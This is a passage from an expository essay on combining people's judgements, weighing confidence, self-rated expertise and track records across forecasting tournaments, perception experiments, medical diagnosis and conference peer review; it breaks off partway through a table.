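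That result compares different people, though. The same person might still forecast better on questions where they rate themselves a 4 than on those where they rate themselves a 2, which would fit the finding that people have some idea of when they know little. An analyst using the ratings would probably do better to subtract each person's usual rating first.

Another problem is that a probability already reflects the forecaster's confidence. Suppose an event has even odds beforehand and two forecasters have independent evidence about it. Ann says 90% and rates her expertise at 4, while Ben says 30% and rates his at 2. Their log-odds, 2.20 and −0.85, add up to 1.35, or a probability of 79%. Ann already has more influence because her forecast is further from 50%. If the analyst also weights the log-odds by expertise, keeping the average weight at 1, the probability rises to 91%. But Ann may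 have said 90% rather than 70% because of her knowledge, in which case the analyst has counted it twice. A separate rating helps only if it adds information that the probability leaves out, such as the difference between the two kinds of 50%, or a tendency of self-described novices to choose probabilities that are too high or too low.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

The group's average forecast was usually too close to 50%, and this mattered more than how the forecasts were weighted. Ungar and colleagues give two reasons. If the right probability is 90%, a forecaster can overestimate it by at most 10 points but can underestimate it by up to 90, so the errors don't cancel. People who know little should also stay near 50%, which pulls the average toward 50%. If half the group knows nothing and says 50%, and the other half has good grounds for saying 90%, the average is only 70%.

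The problem remains even if everyone is well calibrated. Suppose three forecasters each have a different piece of evidence, and each piece alone justifies a forecast of 70%. The average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³ = 12.7 and conclude that the event was 93% likely. If all three had instead relied on the same newspaper article, 70% would be right.

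The usual correction, known as extremizing, raises the odds of the average forecast to a power:

adjusted odds = (odds of the average forecast)^a

The forecast doesn't change when a is 1, but a forecast of 70% becomes 93% when a is 3, as in the example with three separate pieces of evidence. Ungar and colleagues used values between 3 and 4. A related method averages the log-odds and multiplies the average by a similar factor. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that this method significantly outperformed others in a large geopolitical contest.

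How far to push an average forecast toward the extremes depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average needs a strong push when the forecasts come from very different sources, but little when they come from a team that works closely together. The team's members have already shared what they know, so their average reflects it.

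Ungar and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts and then pushing the average toward 0% or 100% worked much better than pushing each person's forecast before averaging. Satopää and colleagues changed forecasts of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds. Such forecasts were common, with at least one of each on all 166 questions they studied.

In their tests, an average that gave each expertise group a weight learned from other questions, and discounted older forecasts, was the least accurate of the seven methods they compared, with a Brier score of 0.102. A version that also moved the average further from 50%, to correct for underconfidence, scored 0.091, or 11% lower.

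Satopää and colleagues then used self-rated expertise in a more promising way. Their model doesn't treat the rating as a weight. It estimates how overcautious each of the five expertise groups tends to be:

log-odds of a forecast = b × log-odds of the crowd's corrected belief + noise

Each group has its own b, and a value below 1 means that the group's forecasts are too close to 50%. All five groups had values below 1, but those with higher self-rated expertise were less overcautious. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) also reports that forecasts from people with higher self-rated expertise needed less extremizing. In the 166-question study, however, the model could not distinguish people who rated themselves 1, the bottom of the scale, from those who rated themselves 2. Satopää and colleagues suggest that people are poor at judging how little they know about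 an unfamiliar topic.

The best version of this model scored 0.082, compared with 0.089 for a simpler one that treated everyone alike and did not correct for caution. This 8% improvement comes from the correction and the expertise groups together. Since correcting for caution helped so much in the other comparison, the expertise ratings probably account for only a small part of the improvement. Scores also varied widely between questions, so luck may explain some of the difference.

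Extremizing makes a forecast worse when the group is wrong. With a = 3, an average of 90% becomes 99.9%. This improves the Brier score by 0.01 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.19 if it doesn't, so extremizing improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 95% of the time. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* mentions an expert who thought, based on later data, that extremizing's success in the tournament was a fluke. The statistical case for some correction is strong, but a value of a that worked for one crowd may be much too high for another.

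### How long forecasting skill lasts

Past accuracy is a far better guide than self-rated expertise, if skill lasts. Each year, the project invited its top 2% of forecasters to work as "superforecasters" the next season. AI Impacts reports that about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' performance in consecutive years was 0.65. The 70% figure may slightly overstate individual skill, because superforecasters benefited from working with one another.

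Atanasov and Himmelstein found less persistence over time. When they split each person's questions at random, accuracy on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74. But the correlation between people's leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons was only 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for the next. In prediction markets, where rank depended on earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. The season-to-season correlations are more relevant to weighting, since an analyst always has to use old questions to choose weights for new ones. They may be lower partly because effort changes as volunteers get tired or busy.

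Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that analysts with plenty of time and money recruit thousands of forecasters, ask more than 100 questions over six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Much less data can still be useful. Researchers used IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition to track how quickly a forecaster's record became informative. By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. In the 2018 season, with unpaid volunteers, most of this early predictive power came from the number of forecasts people had made. Their accuracy became the better predictor after about 40 questions.

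In 2018, after 80 questions had resolved, a model that combined past performance, test results and demographic facts explained 57% of the differences in skill between forecasters on later questions. In 2019, with paid online workers and many more questions open at once, it explained 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200. These question counts include all the questions the tournament had resolved, even those a given forecaster hadn't answered. The average volunteer in 2018 answered only 14 of that season's 188 questions.

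People who choose their own questions can look skilled by choosing easy ones or by forecasting late, when the outcome is almost clear. The 57% figure comes from a method that adjusts for both, and simpler scores explained only 34%. But when researchers weighted the crowd's forecasts by skill, the choice of method made little difference, because most of the benefit came from having any reasonable measure of skill.

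### What accuracy weights gained

An accuracy score treats each forecaster separately, so it can't show whether a person knows something that the rest of the group doesn't. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed measuring each person's contribution to the group. Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues describe the procedure in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*. For every resolved question, the analyst scores the group's forecast with and without the person. The average difference is that person's contribution. Forecasters with a positive contribution get weight in proportion to it, and the rest get none.

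In this example, three imaginary forecasters answer two questions, and both events happen. The group's average forecast has a Brier score of 0.094.

| Forecaster | Question 1 | Question 2 | Own Brier score | Group's score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.090 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.090 |
| C | 50% | 90% | 0.13 | 0.130 |

All three are equally accurate, so weights based on past accuracy would be equal. But A and B duplicate each other, and the group does slightly better when either one is removed. C knows something about the question that the others don't, and the group does much worse without him. Contribution weighting would therefore give C all the weight. That is too much, because C alone scores 0.13, which is worse than the equal average's 0.094. This is unlikely to happen in a large crowd, where many people make positive contributions. A contribution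 measured in one group also may not carry over to another.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two years of the tournament, using people who had answered at least 20 questions. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100, and a forecast of 50% scored 75. The table gives the distance from a perfect score, so lower numbers are better.

| Year | Forecasters | Equal weights | Past-accuracy weights | Contribution weights |
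|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Alone, untrained | 12.0 | 9.3 | 5.9 |
| 2012–13 | Alone, trained | 9.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| 2012–13 | Teams, untrained | 9.2 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 2012–13 | Teams, trained | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 2013–14 | Alone, untrained | 10.2 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| 2013–14 | Alone, trained | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2013–14 | Teams, no coach | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 2013–14 | Teams, with a coach | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

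In six of the eight groups, past-accuracy weights reduced the error by 18% to 30% and contribution weights by 28% to 64%. For the 2013–14 teams, past-accuracy weights reduced the error by 8% in one case and not at all in the other, while contribution weights reduced it by about 10% in both. Those teams were already accurate, and their members had probably shared most of what they knew, which would leave less for any weighting to improve. The very large gains of the first year shrank in the second, so they are a poor guide to the gains to expect in another tournament.

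Chen and colleagues also tried to save money by keeping only the best contributors. When they used 25 practice questions and kept the top 20 people from one group, weighting forecasts by contribution produced 27% less error than weighting them by past accuracy.

All of these comparisons used averages that had not been extremized, meaning pushed away from 50% as a final step. Removing poorly informed people also moves an average away from 50%, so the gains from weighting and extremizing probably overlap, and adding them together would be a mistake.

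Ungar and colleagues compared several other ways the project improved its forecasts. Teams were much more accurate than people working alone, and a short training course in probability or in thinking through scenarios also helped. The researchers then tried three adjustments to the average forecast. Moving it further from 50% helped most, followed by discounting old forecasts, where the best setting reduced a forecast's weight substantially within a few days. Giving more weight to people with better scores on tests of intelligence, personality, political knowledge and numeracy helped least. Those weights were based on tests rather than track records, so this result isn't evidence against weighting by past accuracy.

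*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Pavel Atanasov and other members of the project, tested weights based partly on past accuracy. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons, either by trading in prediction markets or by stating probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But team forecasts beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and recalibrated the result. Superforecasters don't explain this result, since the analysis excluded them, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. However, because the winning method combined teamwork with all three adjustments and also favoured people who updated their forecasts often, its success is good evidence for the full combination but only weak evidence for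 weighting by accuracy.

### Finding good forecasters before the answers are known

A track record takes months to build, and some questions won't resolve for decades, so Atanasov and Himmelstein looked for earlier signs of skill among 515 people who had forecast alone. When a measure was based on the forecasts themselves, they calculated it from half of each person's questions and compared it with accuracy on the other half. Higher numbers in the table indicate a stronger link with good forecasting.

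| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Forecasts close to the group's consensus | 0.60 |
| First forecasts close to the consensus | 0.52 |
| Updating in small steps | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Scores on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| First forecasts far from 50% | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Closeness to the consensus is a form of agreement-based reliability, calculated like a Brier score but with the group's forecast in place of the outcome. It did nearly as well as a real track record because the consensus is usually more accurate than the individuals. Even people's first forecasts were informative, so an analyst could begin weighting a crowd almost as soon as a question opened.

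Like other agreement-based measures, it penalizes people who are right when the group is wrong, so Forecaster C in the earlier example would look unreliable even though the group needs him most. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe a separate experiment with 175 forecasters, in which agreement scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. So these scores are probably safer for reducing the weight of poor forecasters than for choosing a few excellent ones.

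Atanasov and Himmelstein then combined the measures that can be calculated without knowing outcomes in a single model. Closeness to the consensus was the strongest predictor, followed by how far a person's first forecasts were from 50%. Forecasters who agree with the group but give more extreme forecasts tend to be good, as one would expect if the group's average is too cautious. Self-rated expertise added nothing. They advise anyone looking for confident forecasters to track how extreme the forecasters' probabilities are and ignore their self-rated expertise.

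For questions about the distant future, tournament organizers can also reward people for predicting the consensus of a separate group with a good track record. This gives forecasters feedback within days, but it can't correct errors that the reference group shares.

*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 study that trained a statistical model to predict the outcomes of geopolitical events, then used the model's probabilities to weight people's forecasts. The weighted forecasts were more accurate than a simple confidence-weighted average. This is a reason to prefer learned weights to raw confidence, but it is not evidence that learned weights would beat weights based on a good track record.

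## Perception and medical diagnosis experiments: following the more confident judge

Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were almost useless as weights, but stated confidence has done better in experiments where people judge what they see. The simplest way to use it is the more-confident-judge rule, which takes the surer person's answer when two people disagree. For two people, the log-odds rule gives the same result because it always picks the answer with the larger weight.

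### Pairs who discuss what they saw

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested pairs of people on a difficult visual task. Two displays of six striped patches flashed one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer, and then both learned which display was right.

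The researchers measured the sensitivity of each person's answers and of each pair's joint answers, meaning how sharply the answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. In the first experiment, with 15 pairs of roughly similar ability, the pairs were reliably more sensitive than their better member.

A track record could not have produced that gain, because two people who know only which of them has been right more often can do no better than follow that person every time. In another experiment, 14 pairs saw each other's choices and learned the right answer after every trial, but couldn't say how sure they were. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to make the final choice. These pairs did only about as well as their better member. Another 11 pairs talked freely but never learned the right answers, and they still beat their better member. So for people of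 similar ability, talking about a disagreement helped more than a running record of who had been right.

Bahrami and colleagues explain the results with a model in which partners share only their confidence. If s₁ and s₂ are their sensitivities, the best the pair can do is

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive partners are together 1.41 times as sensitive as either one alone. But if one partner has less than about 41% of the other's sensitivity, the pair does worse than the better partner would alone.

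The formula holds if each person's confidence reflects how far the signal stood out from their own visual noise and the pair follows whoever is more confident. The example assumes that the signal always has the same strength, the partners err independently and the better one is right 84% of the time. The last column shows what the pair could achieve by correcting each person's confidence for their ability.

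| Weaker partner's sensitivity, relative to the better one's | Weaker partner alone | Following the more confident | Following corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| 60% | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| 30% | 62% | 82% | 85% |

In the bottom row the pair loses two points by listening to the weaker partner. Noise alone often gives him a strong impression, which he can't tell from a real signal. Suppose an impression 1.5 times as large as a person's own noise makes them feel 93% sure. When they feel this sure, the better partner is right 95% of the time, but the weaker one only 71%. Once the pair corrects for this overconfidence, even a much weaker partner helps a little.

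Bahrami and colleagues tested the prediction on 11 pairs by secretly adding noise to the displays of one partner, both or neither. When both partners saw equally clear displays, the pairs did better than their better partner. When only one saw a noisy display, the pairs showed no reliable benefit overall, and they did worse than the better partner in most cases where the weaker partner had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity.

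But the design made this failure likely. The participants did not know about the noise, which moved between partners at random, so they could not learn whose judgments to discount. Colleagues who have worked together for years might do better, but raters who never meet are in much the same position as Bahrami's participants.

### Taking the surer answer without any discussion

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had students do nearly the same visual task alone, without discussion, and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat then matched 38 of them by accuracy into 19 pairs and, for each trial, took the more confident member's answer. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair, and were more accurate than the better member's in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person to each group raised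 accuracy to 71.9%.

Koriat found the same pattern when 60 students judged which of two European countries was larger or had more people. The rule raised accuracy from 78.4% to 81.4% for area and from 79.7% to 82.0% for population.

These gains are consistent but small. The figures for the visual task imply that paired students disagreed on about 39% of trials, and that the more confident one was right in only about 56% of those disagreements, which makes confidence better than chance but still a weak signal of who is right.

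Koriat had first rescaled everyone's confidence to the same average and spread, so that a habitually confident person's answer wouldn't always be chosen. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it is much easier than adjusting confidence using each person's past accuracy. Rescaling made little difference here, since raw confidence gave the same pattern. It could do harm when partners differ in ability, because the better judge may be right to feel surer on average, and rescaling removes that difference.

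### Questions that mislead most people

Koriat then analysed questions, many of which most people answer incorrectly. Students compared the lengths of irregular lines or the areas of shapes, or answered general-knowledge questions.

| Task | Most people are | Better member overall | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines | wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
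| Shapes | right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes | wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| General knowledge | right | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| General knowledge | wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

On the misleading questions, the less confident answer was the better choice in all three tasks. The fall from 23.1% to 19.2% in general knowledge could be due to chance, but the line and shape tasks together show a clear drop.

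Koriat's explanation is that people answer by bringing to mind a few considerations from a shared stock, and feel surer when those considerations point to the same answer. One of his examples is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. Suppose seven in ten of the things people associate with the two cities suggest Sydney. Each person thinks of three at random, goes with the majority, and feels confident if all three point to the same city. Then 78% of people choose Sydney and 22% choose Canberra. Of those who choose Sydney, 44% feel confident, compared with 12.5% of those who choose Canberra.

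One person is therefore right 21.6% of the time. Two people who go with the more confident of them, and toss a coin when they are equally sure, are right 16.3% of the time. If the same considerations had favoured the right answer, going with the more confident person would have raised accuracy from 78.4% to 83.7%.

In this account, confidence reflects what other people would answer, so it indicates the truth only when most people are right. Koriat's participants didn't know one another's choices, yet their confidence rose with the share of others who had made the same choice. Confidence and agreement-based reliability can therefore both mislead when most people are wrong. Combining them doesn't provide an independent check, which would require some questions with known answers.

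Doctors show the same link. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, a study of repeated diagnoses, found in two data sets that doctors were less confident about cases they disagreed on, whether or not the majority was right. The less confident a doctor was in a diagnosis, the more likely they were to reverse it when they saw the same case again months later. Confidence therefore predicted whether a doctor would repeat a diagnosis, but not necessarily whether it was correct.

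This is a reason to distrust confidence, but not to prefer equal weighting. A majority vote in a large group also gets nearly every misleading question wrong, because most people answer those questions incorrectly. Across the lines and shapes, the confidence rule scored 3.4 points above the better member on ordinary questions and 6.7 points below on misleading ones, so it would do worse overall only if more than about a third of the questions were misleading.

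In The Psychologist, Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel asked whether anyone could recognize in advance the questions that attract confident mistakes. If so, the right policy for those questions would be to follow the least confident person. Gold questions offer a partial answer, since they can show which kinds of question attract such mistakes. Discussion may not help much. In later work by Koriat, described in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, partners kept relying on confidence even when it misled them.

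### Pooled medical diagnoses

Ralf Kurvers, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and his colleagues have tested similar rules on doctors' independent diagnoses. Their early studies counted votes. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) pooled radiologists' decisions about whether to recall women after a mammogram. All three voting rules they tested caught more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms. A study of skin lesions, described in the institute's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*, applied two voting rules to 16,029 diagnoses by 102 dermatologists and other medical professionals.

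A follow-up study by Kurvers and colleagues also tested confidence, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. They used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, and grouped the doctors by computer. They compared each group's best doctor with a majority vote and with the diagnosis of its most confident member. Both rules could beat the best doctor, but only if the members had similar accuracy. If their accuracy differed too much, both rules did worse than the best doctor. This held for groups of different sizes and for best doctors of different ability.

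*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs and magnetic resonance imaging*, a related study of spine images, gives an idea of how similar the doctors' accuracy must be. Pooling beat the best rater when the raters' scores on Youden's index differed by less than about 0.17. The index adds the share of diseased cases a doctor catches to the share of healthy cases they clear, and subtracts 1. A doctor who gets 80% of both kinds of case right scores 0.6, and one who gets 70% of both right scores 0.4, so the gap between them would be slightly too large for pooling to beat the better one.

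That limit applies to majority voting. Bahrami's formula gives a rough limit for the confidence rule. When the better judge is right 84% of the time, the rule only matches that judge's accuracy if the partner is right 66% of the time, a gap of 0.36 on Youden's index. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that confidence accurately reflects what each person saw. Doctors who look at the same blurred image probably need to be closer in ability than this for the rule to help.

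Using confidence safely therefore requires some record of accuracy first, to check that the judges are similarly accurate. Seniority is a poor substitute, since on the difficult cases described in Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct*, trainee doctors were right 44% of the time and senior faculty 50%. If no record exists, the spine study still supports pooling judgments, because groups beat their average member even when they did worse than their best one. If a record shows a wide gap in accuracy, Kurvers advises relying on the best diagnostician.

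Confidence has been less useful in general practice. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of diagnoses by general practitioners, one from written cases and one from consultations with actors playing patients. Pooling the diagnoses with equal weights improved accuracy substantially, while choosing the most confident doctor's diagnosis helped only marginally. More confident doctors were more often right about the written cases, but confidence was not associated with accuracy in the consultations with actors. Few of the doctors ever reported low confidence, which gives a rule based on confidence little basis for choosing between them.

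### Groups of three or more

Following the most confident person ignores everyone else's judgment, which hurts accuracy more as the group grows. Suppose one person votes for A with 80% confidence and two vote for B with 70% confidence each, and all three are well calibrated. The log-odds weights total 1.39 for A and 1.69 for B, so B has a 58% chance of being right, but following the most confident person would mean choosing A.

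Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017), in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, studied the diagnoses of 285 medical students. They found that choosing the most confident student's diagnosis worked best in groups of up to four, but choosing the most common diagnosis worked better in larger groups.

Confidence-weighted majority voting uses everyone's vote and applies the log-odds rule to their stated confidence. It clearly beat a plain majority in the coin experiment by Meyen and colleagues. The seven groups of three in that experiment also discussed each problem and gave joint answers, which were about as accurate as the formula's. The groups gave their members more equal influence than the formula would have and were less confident in the result. That caution would be sensible outside the laboratory, where people often share the same mistakes.

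Conversation can add information that confidence ratings lack. Meyen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wolf Hautz in which pairs of medical students who talked did better than the more confident member's answer. But conversation can also hurt performance. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, a study of people searching images for a target, found that confidence-weighted voting was never worse than a plain majority and was better at most group sizes. Performance fell when the researchers had people work in pairs with restricted communication. Even their first answers, given before they communicated, were wrong 33.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% and 22.6% in two experiments where people worked alone.

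Partners also tend to adjust how they express confidence until they match each other. If they differ in ability, this removes the difference in confidence that should have given the better one more influence. Collecting each person's confidence rating privately avoids the problem.

In another visual-search study, whose abstract Bownds (2017) reprinted, averaging people's confidence beat majority voting when only a minority had the relevant expertise and that minority changed from one decision to the next. In a search through a large image, for instance, only a few people may happen to look at the right spot. Confidence is particularly useful in this setting because a track record shows who searches well in general, but not who saw the target this time.

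### Training scores and confidence in medical image labelling

Companies that need labels for medical images can weight each person's labels by their accuracy on gold questions, which have known answers. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) studied an app on which 315 people, many of them medical students, sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven types. Three-quarters of the pictures came from a training set, and participants learned the right answer after each of those. The researchers used the training scores to combine votes on the remaining pictures.

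About 24 people voted on each test picture, and an unweighted vote was right 78.2% of the time. Dermatologists average 74.7% on this task. Keeping only the seven voters with the best training scores raised accuracy to 80.3%, and the best weighting methods beat the unweighted vote by three to four percentage points.

Following the single voter with the best training score was 78.0% accurate, about the same as following the whole crowd. But when the researchers gave each type of lesion equal weight, that voter's accuracy fell to 69.0%, while the crowd's stayed at 78.2%. The best voters were good at the common lesions but missed more of the rare ones. You can't see this difference in a single overall score for each person, and it matters in medicine because a rare lesion may be the dangerous one.

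In *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making* (Hasan and Trueblood, 2022), undergraduates and medical professionals judged whether images of cells showed cancer and said how sure they were. Counting the professionals' votes equally gave the right answer 86.2% of the time, and weighting them by confidence gave it 88.6% of the time.

Each kind of weight therefore removed about a sixth of the plain vote's errors. But the study of training scores had seven categories and a crowd of very mixed ability, while the study of confidence had two categories and trained professionals, so the similar gains don't show that the weights are equally good. The results do fit the similar-ability condition, because training scores helped where ability varied widely and confidence helped among people with a common training.

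### Are weaker judges more overconfident?

Weighting by confidence would be especially risky if the people who know least were also the most overconfident. The best-known evidence comes from Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who tested students on humour, grammar and logic in 1999. Those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average, but guessed they were at about the 62nd. The students were judging their overall standing, which is closer to self-rated expertise than to confidence in a single answer.

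Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that the pattern could arise even if weak performers were no worse than others at judging their own ability. If most people think they are somewhat above average and have little idea of where they stand, the worst performers will overestimate themselves most because their estimates are similar to everyone else's but their scores are the lowest. For example, if everyone expects to get 70% right, those who get 50% look overconfident by 20 points and those who get 90% look underconfident by 20.

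Luck on the test adds to this. Suppose every rater has a true accuracy of 70%, reports 70% confidence, and answers 20 gold questions. By chance alone, the bottom quarter will score about 57% and the top quarter about 83%. The bottom quarter then looks overconfident by 13 points and the top quarter underconfident by 13, although every rater is perfectly calibrated. Both gaps would disappear if the same groups answered a second set of questions.

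The two objections have different consequences for weighting. If weak and strong raters state the same confidence, then a weak rater's 90% deserves less weight than a strong rater's, whatever the psychological reason. Bahrami's model predicts something like this, since the weaker partner who felt 93% sure was right only 71% of the time. But if the gap comes from luck on the test, correcting for it would penalize good raters who happened to score badly. An analyst can distinguish these cases by using one set of gold questions to identify the weaker raters and a fresh set to measure their overconfidence.

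## Conference peer review: what reviewers' confidence scores add

No later test shows whether a research paper deserved to be accepted, whereas a biopsy can show which of two dermatologists was right about a mole. Machine learning conferences still have to accept or reject thousands of papers at a time. Several reviewers read each paper, write comments, give it a score and say how confident they are. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees about 20 papers, reads the reviews and helps make the decision.

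The confidence score usually runs from 1 to 5. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) give the wording from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, which they chaired. A 1 means the review is "an educated guess". A 3 means the reviewer is fairly confident but did not check the mathematics carefully. A 5 means the reviewer is absolutely certain and knows the relevant literature very well. The scale mixes stated confidence with expertise and effort, so a reviewer who knows the literature well but can't decide about the paper has no obvious score to choose.

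Cortes and Lawrence explain that a reviewer's confidence score helps area chairs decide how much weight to give the review. So conferences already weight judgements by confidence, though without a formula.

### The same papers, reviewed twice

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees, which had different reviewers and area chairs and decided independently. 166 of these papers completed the process.

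| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have disagreed on about 36%. The committees agreed mostly on rejections. Each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, although this figure is imprecise because it rests on few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers that the first accepted.

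NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with 35% expected by chance. As in the first experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process. The conference's growth had not made its decisions noticeably less consistent.

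Consistent decisions can also be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly because both choose the papers with the most references.

### Quality, leniency and opinion

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from the 2014 conference:

score = shared quality of the paper + reviewer's offset + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

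The offset is how lenient or strict a reviewer is with every paper. The last term is whatever remains, such as a liking for a particular paper that other reviewers don't share. The variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the last term. Once the offset is removed, about half the variance in scores therefore comes from shared quality and half from personal opinion.

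"Shared quality" here means only what reviewers have in common, which could include a common prejudice. The model may also overstate how much they have in common. Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores for each paper. They consider this consistent with the model's prediction of 0.50, but that prediction is for two individual reviewers. Averaging three reviewers cuts the variance of personal opinion to a third, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.75 between committees. The observed correlation is lower, possibly because reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper and moved closer to agreement. The model's estimate of shared quality would then include part of that committee's opinion.

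Personal opinion makes up 45% of the total variance and leniency only 9%, so correcting for leniency can't help much. A good weighting would favour reviewers whose scores contain less personal opinion, and it might be possible to identify them by their confidence scores.

### What goes with a high confidence score

Some evidence suggests that reviewers agree more when they are more confident. Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, studied 3,798 papers submitted in 2023 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper was 0.36 overall, but it rose from 0.24 for reviews with a confidence of 2 to 0.49 for reviews with a confidence of 5.

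These correlations can be used to weight the scores. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of r, the ratio of personal to shared variance is (1 − r)/r, which is about 3.2 at a confidence of 2 and 1.0 at a confidence of 5. When reviewers err independently, the best weight for each score is inversely proportional to its personal variance, so a review with a confidence of 5 should count about three times as much as one with a confidence of 2. But only 10% of reviewers reported a confidence of 5, so for most papers the weights would be closer to equal.

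Even a ratio of three may be too high, because confidence depends partly on the paper. In the 2014 experiment, the two committees shared no reviewers, yet their average confidence scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.39. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes everyone more confident. Confident reviewers may then agree with each other because they have easier papers, not because they are better judges. An area chair weighing three reviews of one paper needs to know whether the most confident reviewer is the most reliable, so a fair test would compare confident and hesitant reviewers of the same paper.

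*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) found no link between confidence and agreement, but it compared groups of reviewers. The analysis covered 13,674 reviews from the conference, now NeurIPS, with confidence given on a three-level scale. Senior researchers were more confident than PhD students by about a third of a standard deviation, and reviewers invited by the organizers were more confident, by a similar amount, than authors who had volunteered. To measure agreement, Shah and colleagues took pairs of reviewers who had read the same two papers and checked whether they put the papers in the same order. The invited reviewers did not agree with one another significantly more often than the volunteers did.

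That test had about 280 comparisons among invited reviewers but only 37 to 49 among volunteers, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Its result also doesn't contradict the ICLR result, because seniority may make people sound more confident about everything while each person's confidence still rises on the papers they understand best.

Confident reviewers give slightly more extreme scores. Sun and Kejriwal, in *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, examined 4,332 reviews from ICLR 2019 and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and a score's distance from 5 on a ten-point scale. Weighting by confidence could therefore count a reviewer's confidence twice, once in how extreme the score is and again in its weight.

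More confident reviewers tended to give slightly lower scores at ICLR 2023, where confidence and score had a correlation of −0.115 across 14,359 reviews. Zahorodnii and colleagues take this to mean that better papers receive less confident reviews. It could equally mean that people who know a subject well find more faults. Either way, weighting by confidence would lower the average score of papers whose most confident reviewer is also the harshest. The effect is small, since confidence accounts for just over 1% of the variation in scores, but a small shift can matter near the acceptance threshold. In *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025) analysed about 34,000 reviews from ICLR and four language-technology venues and also found that higher confidence was associated with rejection.

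Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the wording of reviews matches the reviewers' confidence scores. They trained a model to detect hedged sentences, such as claims that a result "might" or "seems to" hold.

| Confidence | Words per review | Sentences | Hedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 12 | 2 |
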